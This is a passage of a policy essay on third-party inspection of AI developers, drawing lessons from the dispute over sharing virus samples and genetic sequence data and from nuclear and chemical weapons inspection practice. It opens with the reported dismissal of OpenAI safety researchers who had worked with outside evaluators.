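About three weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

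Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing intellectual property. Wang says the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had once needed this access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. The three believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and they fear it will use the dismissals to pull back from METR.

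OpenAI, however, told NPR (in a report carried by KJZZ) that all three had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also says it strongly agrees with the researchers' recommendations, which include continued work with third-party researchers. METR declined to comment.

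OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged violations, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right, but contact with an evaluator seems to have been part of the company's case. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with a third-party safety organisation. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. An inspection agreement would need to set out in writing what staff may tell inspectors, and protect staff who follow those rules.

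### Does secrecy also hide bad news?

Some critics suspect that companies also use secrecy to avoid unwelcome findings. In 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

OpenAI has faced a similar complaint about its economic research. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* cites unnamed sources who told Wired that at least two employees left partly because they felt the company was reluctant to publish evidence that AI could harm the economy. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in a memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but should build solutions as well as publish research. If the sources are right, fear of losing the model weights can't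 explain the reluctance, because publishing economic research doesn't expose the weights.

The differences between companies also suggest that security is only part of the explanation. Hurel and colleagues cite research that found some developers fairly open to outsiders, while others gave them almost no access to unreleased models. Their own matrix, from a project that Google supported, rates the risks of granting access but not the harm that might follow if testers miss a fault because the developer kept them out.

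Companies probably aren't holding back only to hide bad news. The METR and Redwood report revealed the scale of the Hugging Face attack, which reflected poorly on OpenAI, and Anthropic regularly publishes cases in which people have misused its models.

One way to test a secrecy claim is to offer the developer a check that avoids the stated risk. A developer that fears its weights will leak should be willing to let inspectors run tests on its own machines. If it refuses that too, and cannot name another risk, its claim becomes much less convincing. Similarly, an agreement could let the developer remove specific trade secrets from a published report, with someone outside the company deciding disputes.

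## What happened when countries sought a return for sharing virus samples?

Governments have argued for decades about what a country should get in return for letting others use its biological resources. In one of the fiercest disputes, Indonesia stopped sending samples of a deadly bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO) in December 2006, and it took more than four years to negotiate a settlement.

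### Who owns a genetic resource?

For a long time, botanists and other collectors from rich countries took plants and animals from poorer ones without asking permission. Companies then sold or patented products made from some of them, a practice critics called biopiracy. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke (2021), in *Arguments Against the Inequitable Distribution of Vaccines*, describe this as treating poor countries' resources as public goods and rich countries' products as private ones.

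The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty, changed the legal position by recognising that states have sovereign rights over the genetic resources in their territory. Anyone who wants to use these resources must get the country's "prior informed consent" and agree terms with it. This exchange became known as access and benefit-sharing (ABS). Its original purpose was conservation. Clearing a forest often pays better in the short term than keeping it, but a country that earns money from products based on the forest's plants has a reason to protect the forest.

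The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 built a system of permits and contracts on these rights. For example, a company that wanted to develop a drug from a Kenyan plant might need a permit from the Kenyan authorities and a contract stating what it owed in return, such as royalties or training for local scientists. Countries were slow to pass the necessary laws. *Study on experiences gained with the development and implementation* (Morgera, 2015) found that only 14 countries had submitted their measures to the official register by October 2015, although the EU also had a regulation covering its 28 members.

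The convention's negotiators were mainly concerned with species worth conserving, but they defined genetic material as anything of "plant, animal, microbial or other origin" that contains functional units of heredity, which arguably includes viruses.

### Why Indonesia stopped sharing

Countries had been sending influenza samples to a WHO network since the 1950s. Four centres, in Tokyo, Melbourne, London and Atlanta, analysed the samples, and a WHO committee chose the strains for the next vaccine. Any company could get the viruses for free. No treaty required countries to take part.

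Few people objected while influenza vaccine was mostly a product for rich countries. Manufacturers made some 250–300 million doses a year, mostly for people in developed countries, according to Garrett and Fidler (2007) in *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*. H5N1, a strain of bird flu that also infected people, made the vaccine important to all countries. Indonesia had 116 human cases between July 2005 and December 2007, more than any other country, and 81 per cent of those patients died, according to Hong (2018) in *Viral Sovereignty*. The virus did not spread easily between people, but scientists feared that it might mutate to do so.

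*Haggling over viruses* (Elbe, 2010) traces how Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, lost faith in the WHO's virus-sharing network. In 2005 she tried to buy the antiviral drug Tamiflu for Indonesian patients. By her account, she could not get any because Western countries with no human cases were stockpiling it, so Indonesia had to rely on supplies from Australia and Thailand. In 2006 an Australian journalist told her that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given to the network.

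Indonesia objected that the WHO's guidelines barred laboratories from passing samples outside the network without the consent of the country that supplied them. The WHO acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared H5N1 samples without that consent. Companies then offered Indonesia the new vaccines at commercial prices, which Indonesia considered unaffordable for its more than 220 million people.

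Supari halted the sharing in December 2006. She wanted a formal contract recognising the viruses as Indonesian, and better access to vaccines for developing countries. She had more bargaining power than a minister in her position normally would, because the Indonesian strain was more virulent than others and a vaccine based on it would be especially useful.

Indonesia also sought its own deal, signing a memorandum in February 2007 with Baxter, an American drug company, about possible vaccine production. In a joint statement with the WHO that month, Indonesia promised to resume sharing samples, but the statement failed to end the impasse, according to Fidler (2008) in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*. Gerhardsen (2007), in *Indonesian Avian Flu Stance Reveals Potential Weakness In Global System*, reports that the WHO still had no new samples three weeks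 later. Baxter told Gerhardsen that the memorandum gave the company no exclusive rights and that it had encouraged Indonesia to share with the WHO as well.

The WHO had meanwhile offered Indonesia a better laboratory and as much vaccine as it needed. Supari refused because she wanted vaccines as a right, not as charity. Her refusal suggests that she wanted more than doses for Indonesia, but it also prolonged the gap in surveillance.

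### Was Indonesia entitled to refuse?

The critics worried mainly about surveillance. Influenza viruses change constantly, and a laboratory can spot a dangerous mutation only in a sample it receives. Garrett and Fidler call Indonesia's refusal to share "distressing and potentially dangerous". They note that the country had a cluster of probable human-to-human infections in 2006, and that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. Without Indonesian samples, scientists would also struggle to keep diagnostic tests and vaccines up to date. If the virus started to spread between people in Indonesia, Indonesians would be among the first to suffer from a late warning.

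The United States argued that countries had a legal duty to share samples "without preconditions". It relied on the revised International Health Regulations, the WHO's binding rules on outbreaks, which took effect in June 2007. These require states to give the WHO "public health information" about possible international emergencies. Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, said that countries withholding the virus would fail to comply with the regulations.

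Fidler sets out the arguments for and against reading the regulations as requiring states to share samples. Such a duty would serve the regulations' purpose, since information about a new virus is of limited use if nobody else can study it. But Indonesia had the better argument on the wording, because the regulations never expressly mention this duty. They list the information that states must provide, such as case numbers and laboratory results, and refer separately to "biological substances" in an article on transport. An earlier draft required states to provide samples if they suspected a deliberate release, but the final text left this out.

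Indonesia's reliance on the Convention on Biological Diversity was more debatable. Fidler argues that the convention rewards countries for conserving and cultivating useful resources, whereas H5N1 had spread to Indonesia, which wanted to eradicate it. This is a reasonable point about the treaty's purpose, but the treaty's definition of genetic material makes no exception for harmful organisms. The WHO's members later recognised states' sovereign rights over their biological resources in the settlement.

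The critics had a stronger case about the consequences. Fidler distinguishes between samples used to assess risk and samples used to make products. Indonesia could in principle have let laboratories monitor the virus while keeping it from companies. But it would have given up most of its leverage, and the network had already passed on Indonesia's viruses without consent.

Supari accused the United States of wanting the samples for biological weapons, and some Indonesian officials thought she was trying to distract people from political failures. But many other governments shared her complaint about vaccines, and in May 2008 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing countries, backed Indonesia's position. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* recounts how the dispute over access intensified again a year later, when a different influenza strain, H1N1,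 caused a pandemic.

### How the 2011 framework works

In May 2007 the World Health Assembly, the meeting of the WHO's member states, called for timely sharing of viruses and fair sharing of the benefits. It asked the director-general to set up a vaccine stockpile and to draft standard terms for samples. Indonesia shared some samples from two fatal cases that September, but talks continued for years. The United States objected to making benefits a condition of sharing samples. Its health secretary, Mike Leavitt, summed up Indonesia's principle as "share samples, get paid".

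The Assembly finally adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework in May 2011. The framework puts virus sharing and benefit-sharing "on an equal footing" and uses two standard contracts, or material transfer agreements:

- The first, SMTA 1, covers samples that national laboratories send to the WHO's laboratories and that move within the network.
- The second, SMTA 2, is between the WHO and anyone outside the network who receives a sample, such as a vaccine manufacturer or a university.

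The WHO records the movement of samples in a public database, and each shipment carries a notice that the recipient must sign an SMTA 2. A recipient can normally pass the material only to someone who has also signed a contract with the WHO. A 2019 amendment, included in the WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022), clarifies that some indirect uses of the material also require a contract.

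The contract asks more of some recipients than others. Universities and other research bodies have only to consider offering something in return. Makers of diagnostic tests and similar products must choose one commitment, and makers of vaccines or antivirals must choose at least two. The model contract published by the WHO gives the second group six options:

| Option | What the manufacturer promises |
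|---|---|
| A1 | Donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine production to the WHO |
| A2 | Reserve at least 10 per cent of that production for the WHO at affordable prices |
| A3 | Donate an agreed number of antiviral treatments |
| A4 | Reserve an agreed number of antiviral treatments at affordable prices |
| A5 | License its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms |
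| A6 | Grant royalty-free licences to those manufacturers or to the WHO |

The 10 per cent figures are negotiable between 5 and 20 per cent.

Suppose a manufacturer makes 100 million doses during a pandemic and chooses to donate 10 per cent, or 10 million, to the WHO. It would still need to make a second commitment. If it chose A2 at the same rate, it would reserve another 10 million doses for the WHO to buy at an affordable price, leaving 80 million to sell as it wished.

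The timing of the donation matters as much as its size. The promise applies to "real time" production, so the WHO should not have to wait until the manufacturer has filled its other orders. If the factory made 10 million doses a month, a 10 per cent donation would be a million. If each person needed two doses, the factory's entire monthly output would protect 5 million people, or roughly 2 per cent of Indonesia's population at the time of the dispute.

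A vaccine manufacturer could also meet its obligations by choosing the two licensing options, without promising any doses. Licences could do more good in the long run if they helped developing countries make their own vaccines, but they would be of little immediate use to a country without a suitable factory.

The WHO distributes donated vaccines according to public health risk and need, so Indonesia would have no special claim to a vaccine based on an Indonesian virus, and a country that had never supplied a sample could receive more. This is fairer to patients, but it gives governments less reason to share samples, as Eccleston-Turner and Rourke point out. Some scholars want to separate sample sharing from vaccine distribution altogether.

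Manufacturers that use the WHO network also pay a yearly cash contribution. Unlike the vaccine pledges, these payments do not depend on a pandemic. Huvos (2026) says in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* that the money has supported work in 86 countries, including work on laboratories, surveillance and the regulation of medicines.

### What the framework has delivered

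WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that recipients have signed more than 100 SMTA 2 contracts and that manufacturers have contributed $350 million, or about $23 million a year. Even if all of it had gone to the 86 countries, each would have received an average of less than $300,000 a year. Huvos acknowledges that the funds are limited and says they supplement other sources.

Most of the contracts are with research bodies. An undated count in WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* lists 76 academic and research institutions, 29 of which had voluntarily offered something in return. Fewer manufacturers have signed, but their commitments are much larger. WHO had 19 contracts with manufacturers after signing eight new agreements in 2025, according to its *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026). New contracts sometimes replace old ones, because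 WHO and each manufacturer must review their agreement at least every four years.

The manufacturers' contracts cover more than 900 million vaccine doses for future pandemics, along with antivirals, diagnostic kits and syringes. The WHO puts its share at about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production. Together, these figures imply a total output of about 8 billion doses. The WHO would receive fewer doses if total output were lower. In 2009 consultants estimated that the world could make 2.5 billion doses of H5N1 vaccine in the first year of a pandemic, and 11 per cent of that would be only 275 million.

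Nobody knows whether manufacturers will keep their vaccine pledges, because there has been no influenza pandemic since the framework began. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke fear that manufacturers will have more bargaining power. The model contract leaves important terms open, including liability, warranties and termination, and a manufacturer with scarce vaccine will have plenty of other buyers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries undermined COVAX, a scheme for buying vaccines for poorer countries, by offering manufacturers attractive terms in separate deals to get priority.

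COVAX is an imperfect comparison because the influenza contracts are already in place and bind the manufacturers. But they do not bind the governments of the countries where the factories are, so a government could still ban vaccine exports until it had protected its own population, leaving a manufacturer unable to deliver on time.

The framework also covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. For other diseases, countries have had mixed success in asserting their rights:

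- **MERS.** In 2012 a doctor in Saudi Arabia sent a patient's sample to a Dutch medical centre, which identified a new coronavirus. The centre applied for a patent relating to the virus's genome and supplied the virus to other laboratories under its own contract. The Saudi government protested that this violated its rights, but the Dutch centre went on sharing it.
- **Ebola.** Foreign laboratories helped West African countries during the epidemic of 2014–16, then took many samples abroad without an agreement. The governments have since tried to assert their rights, which is difficult once the samples have left.
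- **Zika.** After the outbreak of 2015, confusion over Brazil's ABS law delayed exports of samples. While Brazilian and American officials were negotiating terms, the virus reached Puerto Rico, a US territory, and Brazil lost much of its bargaining power.

Indonesia forced negotiations partly because it kept control of a particularly valuable strain. But companies can now do some of their work from a virus's genetic sequence without a physical sample, and the framework does not require them to share benefits in return for sequence data.

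### The US agreements with African states

The United States has sought samples through direct agreements with African governments. In September 2025 the State Department published its America First Global Health Strategy, which called for giving health aid through deals with individual governments. American negotiators also asked for separate specimen-sharing agreements. According to press accounts of a leaked draft, governments would provide samples and genetic data from pathogens with epidemic potential for 25 years, although the aid deals were to last only about five.

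Critics objected that the draft did not guarantee countries access to vaccines or drugs made from their samples. Zimbabwe gave this as a reason for rejecting a $367 million health deal in February 2026. Many governments depend on American aid for HIV treatment, which makes such deals hard to refuse. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke had warned years earlier that developing countries often cannot turn down a deal with short-term benefits, even if it may harm them later.

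The US government argues that finding outbreaks early and containing them abroad protects Americans. It also presents the agreements as a way to make countries less dependent on aid, by giving governments more responsibility for their own health systems. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, which gave it another reason to arrange its own supply of samples. The deals offer countries substantial funding before any pandemic, which the influenza framework mostly does not. But much of the money would continue programmes that the United States already supported, so it is questionable how much of it counts as payment for the samples.

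The agreements could also weaken the WHO's negotiations on sharing other pathogens, because a country that has already promised its samples to the United States has less to bargain with. In May 2026, WHO members agreed that those negotiations needed more time.

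## What changed when the shared resource became data?

The influenza framework's contracts depend on physical control of the virus, because a laboratory can refuse to ship it until the recipient signs. Sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical units in an organism's DNA or RNA, records much of the useful information in a sample as a text file, which can be shared without shipping the sample.

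### How a download avoids a sample contract

Suppose a Kenyan institute sends a soil bacterium to a German university under a contract that entitles the institute to a share of any profits. The university sequences the bacterium and puts the result in a public database, as scientific journals usually expect. A company in California downloads the file, finds a useful enzyme and sells it. The company never signed the contract, so the institute can't enforce it against the company. The institute might have a claim against the university if the contract covered sequence data, but the university made no money from the enzyme.

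Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments Years After Countries Agreed To* (2026) describes a gap in the existing rules, including the Nagoya Protocol, which do not clearly cover genetic information once someone has uploaded it. The link to the country of origin can disappear unless the original agreement covers sequences or the database records where the sample came from. A 2024 study for the biodiversity convention found that a country of origin was recorded for only 16 per cent of sequences in the main public databases.

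COVID-19 showed how much a company can do with a genetic sequence alone. Scientists published the new coronavirus's sequence in January 2020, and within days Moderna and US government researchers had settled the design of a vaccine without waiting for a sample from China. A laboratory that needs the virus itself can sometimes rebuild it. Researchers in Switzerland received synthetic DNA and within a week had used it to make most of a live copy of the coronavirus. Nobody can rebuild a tree from its sequence, but a company may need only one of the tree's genes, which it can order from a DNA manufacturer and insert into yeast.

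Researchers still need samples for some work, such as using live virus to test whether a vaccine produces antibodies that stop it. But a country that withheld its samples today would have less leverage than Indonesia had in 2006 if the sequence was already public.

### What counts as digital sequence information?

Negotiators use the term "digital sequence information" (DSI) for genetic sequence data stored and shared as files. They have argued about the term since 2016 and still haven't agreed on a definition. Mondaq's *The Cali Fund And DSI* lists three groups of data that have been considered in drafts: DNA and RNA, proteins, and metabolites (the chemicals that an organism's cells produce). Some proposals would add the three-dimensional structures of molecules.

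The definition of DSI affects who owes something. A protein's make-up follows from the gene that encodes it, so if DSI covered only DNA and RNA, a company could work from a protein database and say it had used no DSI. Extending the definition to metabolites would prevent this, but it would also cover a chemist who copied a plant compound from a published formula and never looked at a gene. A broader definition brings in more potential payers but makes it harder for a company to know whether it owes anything.

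A second dispute concerns what counts as "direct and indirect use" of DSI. A company that reads a gene to make an enzyme uses the data directly. It is less clear how to classify a cosmetics firm that buys the enzyme, or a software company that trains a model on millions of sequences. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed in 2024 that companies benefiting in either way should pay, but had not settled what indirect use covers.

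### The Cali Fund: charging companies by size

The agreement the parties reached in Cali, Colombia, in 2024 set up a fund that companies should pay into according to their size if their industry relies on genetic data, as pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, biotechnology, and plant and animal breeding do. The fund does not attempt to trace individual sequences. Under the terms given in Hindustan Times' *Cali COP16 takeaways*, a company should contribute if it exceeds at least two of three thresholds, averaged over the preceding three years: $20 million in total assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The suggested rate is 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue.

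A drug company with $1 billion in revenue and $100 million in profit exceeds the thresholds for sales and profit, so its assets make no difference. One per cent of its profit and 0.1 per cent of its revenue are both $1 million, but only because its profit is a tenth of its revenue. If its profit rose to $200 million on the same revenue, the profit-based figure would double, and the company would presumably prefer to pay the revenue-based one. A biotechnology firm with large assets and sales but no profit could owe nothing on the profit basis.

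Half the money is for Indigenous peoples and local communities, for their part in conserving biodiversity. In the example, that would be $500,000.

The company's payment would also be about 94 times what the fund had received by 10 November 2026. Five small companies had given a total of $10,588, according to Asianet Newsable. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* names three of them: TierraViva AI ($1,000) and Prozomix ($5,000) in Britain, and E-BIOM ($1,085) in Belgium. No major drug, agricultural or biotechnology company had paid.

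The fund's designers had mentioned $1 billion a year. A London School of Economics study later identified 21,690 potential contributors in 100 countries. At the suggested rates, they would pay about $3.65 billion a year, an average of roughly $168,000 each. The potential total is an estimated $929 million after allowing for uneven participation and different levels of DSI use.

### Why have companies not paid?

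The simplest explanation is that companies don't have to contribute. The Cali decision says that they "should" and invites governments to encourage them. According to Pakhi Das of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet, quoted in The Straits Times, no country has a law that rewards contributions, and none is debating one. A company that pays when its competitors don't has higher costs than they do. The United States, which has a large biotechnology industry, has never joined the convention, so its government isn't committed to the scheme.

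Companies also complain that they might pay twice. Brazil, India and South Africa have their own benefit-sharing laws, and a company that pays into the fund may still owe money under them. Mondaq reports that Britain, Chile, Germany and others support a principle of "pay once, comply everywhere". For that to work, countries with national laws would have to accept the fund's certificate of payment in place of their own charges. They would be giving up a claim they can enforce in return for a share of a nearly empty fund.

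The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations adds that the fund relies on inaccurate assumptions about how companies use data to discover medicines. The charge applies to a company's total profit or revenue, so a firm that consults a public sequence once could owe as much as one whose main products depend on such sequences. That objection has some force, but it doesn't explain why companies that plainly depend on the data have also paid nothing.

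Astrid Schomaker, the convention's executive secretary, called the fund's income disappointing but unsurprising for a new instrument, according to El Espectador's *COP17*. The fund opened in February 2025, so it may be too early to call it a failure. But waiting won't by itself give companies a reason to pay if their competitors still don't.

### What the Yerevan conference decided

The parties met again in Yerevan, Armenia, from 19 to 31 October 2026. They confirmed the suggested rates, according to *Cop17* in the Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling, but payment remains voluntary. They left several other rules, including how to calculate contributions and hold databases accountable, for further talks before the next conference, in Quito in 2028.

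The conference president's draft decision, contained in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, shows what those talks are likely to cover. It proposed a working group, subject to funding, and invited views on what "direct and indirect use" means. It also stated that the fund would not affect national benefit-sharing measures, which would leave the problem of double payment unresolved.

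The draft also raised the possibility of charging for particular products and services. Delegates had discussed this in August, along with tools for making DSI use more transparent, according to a United Nations transcript. Charging for products would answer the complaint about companies that make little use of sequences, but someone would then have to establish which products depended on DSI. The fund charges whole companies to avoid that question.

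### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

WHO members have chosen the harder task of attaching obligations to the sequences of dangerous pathogens. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the rules on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) to an annex. The agreement cannot open for signature until the World Health Assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. This order makes sense for governments on both sides, because a country that signed first would be promising to share its pathogens, or to make its drug companies share vaccines, without knowing the terms.

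Under the main agreement, participating manufacturers are to make 20 per cent of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic, as they produce it. The annex still has to establish which manufacturers count as participants, and that depends on whether downloading a sequence creates an obligation.

Negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026. Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty Reveal* carries an account by Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute, who says that the draft contained almost no "green text", the marking for agreed wording. Diplomats first had to learn how laboratories, databases and drug development work. They also disagreed about substance:

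- whether companies should share products only in a pandemic or also in lesser emergencies, such as the Ebola outbreak then under way in central Africa
- whether companies' payments should merely cover the system's running costs or rise with sales
- whether users of sequences should have to identify themselves and sign a contract.

The last point was the most relevant to data. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries wanted to keep anonymous access to sequences, while developing countries feared that they would share their data with no guarantee of getting vaccines in return. Anonymous access would make it impossible to identify who downloaded a sequence and ask them for a 20 per cent share in return.

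### The African and European models

*Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes two detailed systems for sharing sequences, one put forward by African countries and the other by the EU in July 2026. In the African "federated" model, sequences stay on computers that countries or regional centres control, and a central catalogue directs users to them. Because scientists already use several platforms, the EU's "hybrid" model lets open and registered databases exist side by side.

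| | African federated model | EU hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where sequences are | With the country or a regional centre | On several platforms, open or registered |
| Who registers | Every user, once, with the catalogue | Users of registered databases; users of open ones can stay anonymous |
| What users accept | Any local terms; manufacturers also accept a data agreement and sign a WHO contract | Binding duties that vary with the type of user and the emergency |
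| What a tracer could use | Requests tied to each user's credential | Access records at registered databases; identifiers on sequences, if countries agree on their use |

Under the African proposal, manufacturers would commit by contract to donate 10 per cent of the products they develop and supply another 10 per cent at cost. Users would send their analysis to the data and receive only the results. The EU and others worry that such a system would slow research in an emergency. In response, the proposal cites a European network for genomic data that works in a similar way across 22 countries and answers queries in about 5 to 30 minutes.

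That comparison is more helpful on speed than on control. The European network handles human genomes, and a researcher studying disease can often use a statistic about thousands of people without seeing anyone's genome. But a vaccine designer usually needs the sequence of at least one of the virus's proteins, so the answer to the query has to include the part worth copying. From then on, the country relies on its contract with the manufacturer. Unlike an open database, the federated model would give the country a named party to hold to that contract.

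The hybrid model is closer to what scientists already do. During two outbreaks in 2026, researchers used the same database, Pathoplexus, to share sequences on different terms. Researchers in Switzerland published a hantavirus sequence with no restrictions, while Ugandan and Congolese researchers let anyone read their Ebola sequence but restricted its use. Adam Strobeyko, also of the Geneva Graduate Institute, concludes in Health Policy Watch that imposing a single model on every pathogen database is technically and legally impossible.

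But a company that can find what it needs in an open database has little reason to use the registered one. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries, objects that the hybrid model would allow sharing without any benefit-sharing conditions, contrary to the Pandemic Agreement. Alexandra Finch of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention favours a hybrid system but would add enforceable obligations and persistent identifiers.

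A persistent identifier is a permanent code attached to a sequence, and the same code could appear in a scientific paper, a patent or an application to sell a vaccine. Most negotiators now accept that sequences should have one, though they disagree about its purpose. The code would help honest users show where a sequence came from, but anyone who wanted to hide the source could delete it in seconds.

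### Where the talks stand

The September round ended without consensus. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO*, written for Third World Network, that the mood was calm and positions were converging, but that delegates were still discussing which laboratories and databases should take part and how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential".

Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks at the start of November (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). On 13 November, after two more weeks of negotiation, members reaffirmed their aim to finish in time for the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May*). They had earlier left open the possibility of a special session in 2026, which now looks unlikely.

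Meanwhile, the United States had signed nearly three dozen of its separate health agreements by late April. Moon compares them to termites in a house still under construction.

### Control by the database

The people who run a database can set conditions without waiting for a treaty. The two best-known approaches are those of GenBank and GISAID.

GenBank, which the US government runs, exchanges data with partner databases in Europe and Japan. Anyone can download from them without registering, and the three record 34 million downloads a year. This makes it easy to combine sequences from many countries, check someone else's results or build software that uses the data automatically. Critics complain that the openness is one-sided, because communities have to document the resources they conserve while a company that uses the data commercially may remain unidentified. Scientists who publish quickly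 also risk seeing a better-funded laboratory analyse their data first.

GISAID began in 2008, partly in response to the bird flu dispute, when some laboratories and governments were unwilling to put influenza sequences in open databases. Users register under their own names and agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data, to try to work with them, and not to pass the data to anyone unregistered. Laboratories shared so many coronavirus sequences on these terms that GISAID became the dominant database of the pandemic. This is good evidence that some scientists share more readily when they know who will use their work and on what conditions, although the habit of using GISAID for influenza probably helped too.

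GISAID's critics object to the same conditions. In 2021 hundreds of scientists called for laboratories to put coronavirus sequences in open databases, because GISAID's ban on passing data along made it hard to combine datasets and publish the data behind an analysis. In 2023 GISAID suspended the access of scientists who had analysed Chinese data from the market in Wuhan linked to early COVID-19 cases. It said they had broken its terms, which they denied, and it later restored their access. The episode shows that the operators of a database with no outside supervision can rule on their own disputes with users, sometimes during an emergency, when losing access for even a few days matters.

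GISAID's conditions also fall well short of benefit-sharing. They protect scientific credit but do not require a vaccine maker to donate doses or pay the country that supplied a sequence. GISAID could in principle add such a duty, but companies might then look for the same sequence in GenBank, unless the laboratory that produced it had chosen not to submit it there.

Pathoplexus, the newer database that the hantavirus and Ebola researchers used, offers a compromise by letting scientists choose between open release and restrictions that expire after a set time. The temporary restrictions give a laboratory time to publish its own work before others can freely publish using the data. They would do less for a country that wanted vaccines several years later.

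### Can anyone trace a copied sequence?

A database can record the first download of a file, but not what happens to the file afterwards. Suppose 1,000 registered users download a sequence and one of them emails it to a colleague. The colleague's copy is identical to the original and appears in no log. If GISAID can identify the user who leaked it, it can close that user's account, but it can't retrieve the copy. The federated model would have the same problem once a sequence had left the country's computers.

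A sequence can sometimes indicate whose data a company used. A company that applies for a patent on a vaccine may have to disclose the sequence it used, and anyone can compare that with the databases. But viruses from neighbouring countries can be almost identical, so a match may not show whose file the company downloaded. Companies also alter sequences to make them work better, and a program trained on thousands of sequences may produce a new one that doesn't closely match any of them.

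The High Seas Treaty, which took effect in January 2026, deals with this partly by charging governments. Material that researchers collect in international waters gets a batch identifier that is meant to stay with the sequence data. But developed countries that have joined the treaty must also make annual payments to a fund, linked to their contributions to the treaty's budget. The first payments therefore don't depend on finding out who used which sequence, although taxpayers then pay for a benefit that may go mostly to companies.

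Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a campaign group on access to medicines, would move the check to the finished product. Cullinan reports that it wants governments to require any manufacturer that registers or sells pandemic products to show that it has a binding agreement with the WHO on access to those products. This would apply whether the company got the sequence from a registered database, an open one or a colleague. KEI argues that companies will often be able to get sequences outside the official system, and will then have little reason to sign that system's contracts.

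This rule looks like the strongest of the proposals for vaccines, because a manufacturer can hide a download much more easily than a product it wants to sell to millions of people. It would work only if governments with large markets adopted it and were willing to delay a vaccine during a pandemic, when the pressure to approve it would be greatest. Developing countries would also have to accept that their right to vaccines no longer came from supplying the sequence, their main source of leverage since Indonesia's dispute with the WHO. The rule could not detect a use that never led to a product for sale, such as secret weapons research.

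## How does a copyable model differ from a physical sample?

*Keep talking while everything gets sequenced*, by Aubry, Walckiers and Frison (2026), describes health and environmental governance as outpaced by the "dematerialisation" of genetic resources, the shift from specimens to files. Model weights have always been files. Yet most plans for AI inspection borrow from nuclear and chemical inspectors, who work with physical samples such as dust, liquids and soil. Some of their methods would work equally well on a model, but others work only because physical samples can't be sent over the internet.

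### How inspectors handle samples

IAEA inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work by wiping surfaces with a 10-centimetre-square cotton cloth, which picks up millions of dust particles. Wagman's *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* describes the procedure. Inspectors first swipe their own clothing to account for any particles they brought with them. They work in pairs, one handling the cloths and the other the equipment, to limit contamination. Staff at the agency's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, then relabel each sample and screen it for radioactive material, and at least two laboratories analyse it in detail.

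According to the IAEA, the new label omits the country and place of collection, so a Russian or American laboratory doesn't know whose facility the sample came from. The agency also sends out quality-control samples disguised as real ones, to check that the laboratories measure correctly. The methods can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material. One of them dissolves the whole cloth and takes three to four weeks.

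Chemical inspectors divide a sample into eight portions, according to an undated OPCW leaflet. One goes to the inspected state for reference, two are for tests on site, and five are for outside laboratories if the case needs them. At least two laboratories must then analyse the sample. The state can use its reference portion to run its own test and dispute the result. The underlying rule, quoted in a conference presentation by Milbrath, entitles the state to keep portions or duplicates of every sample and to watch any analysis on site.

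To show they are still competent, the outside laboratories normally take a test at least once a year, and their last three grades must be three As or two As and a B, according to the OPCW (2021). A laboratory that does badly may face suspension. The tests also cover the chain of custody, the record of who held a sample at each stage, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets inspectors choose what to inspect and bars the state from seizing their samples. The state can reject a proposed inspector, but only before it receives notice of an inspection. An AI body could use the same rule for inspectors whom a host government distrusts. Chemical weapons inspectors bring their own approved equipment, which the state may examine when they arrive. They may not operate the plant, so they ask the staff to run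 any process they need to see.

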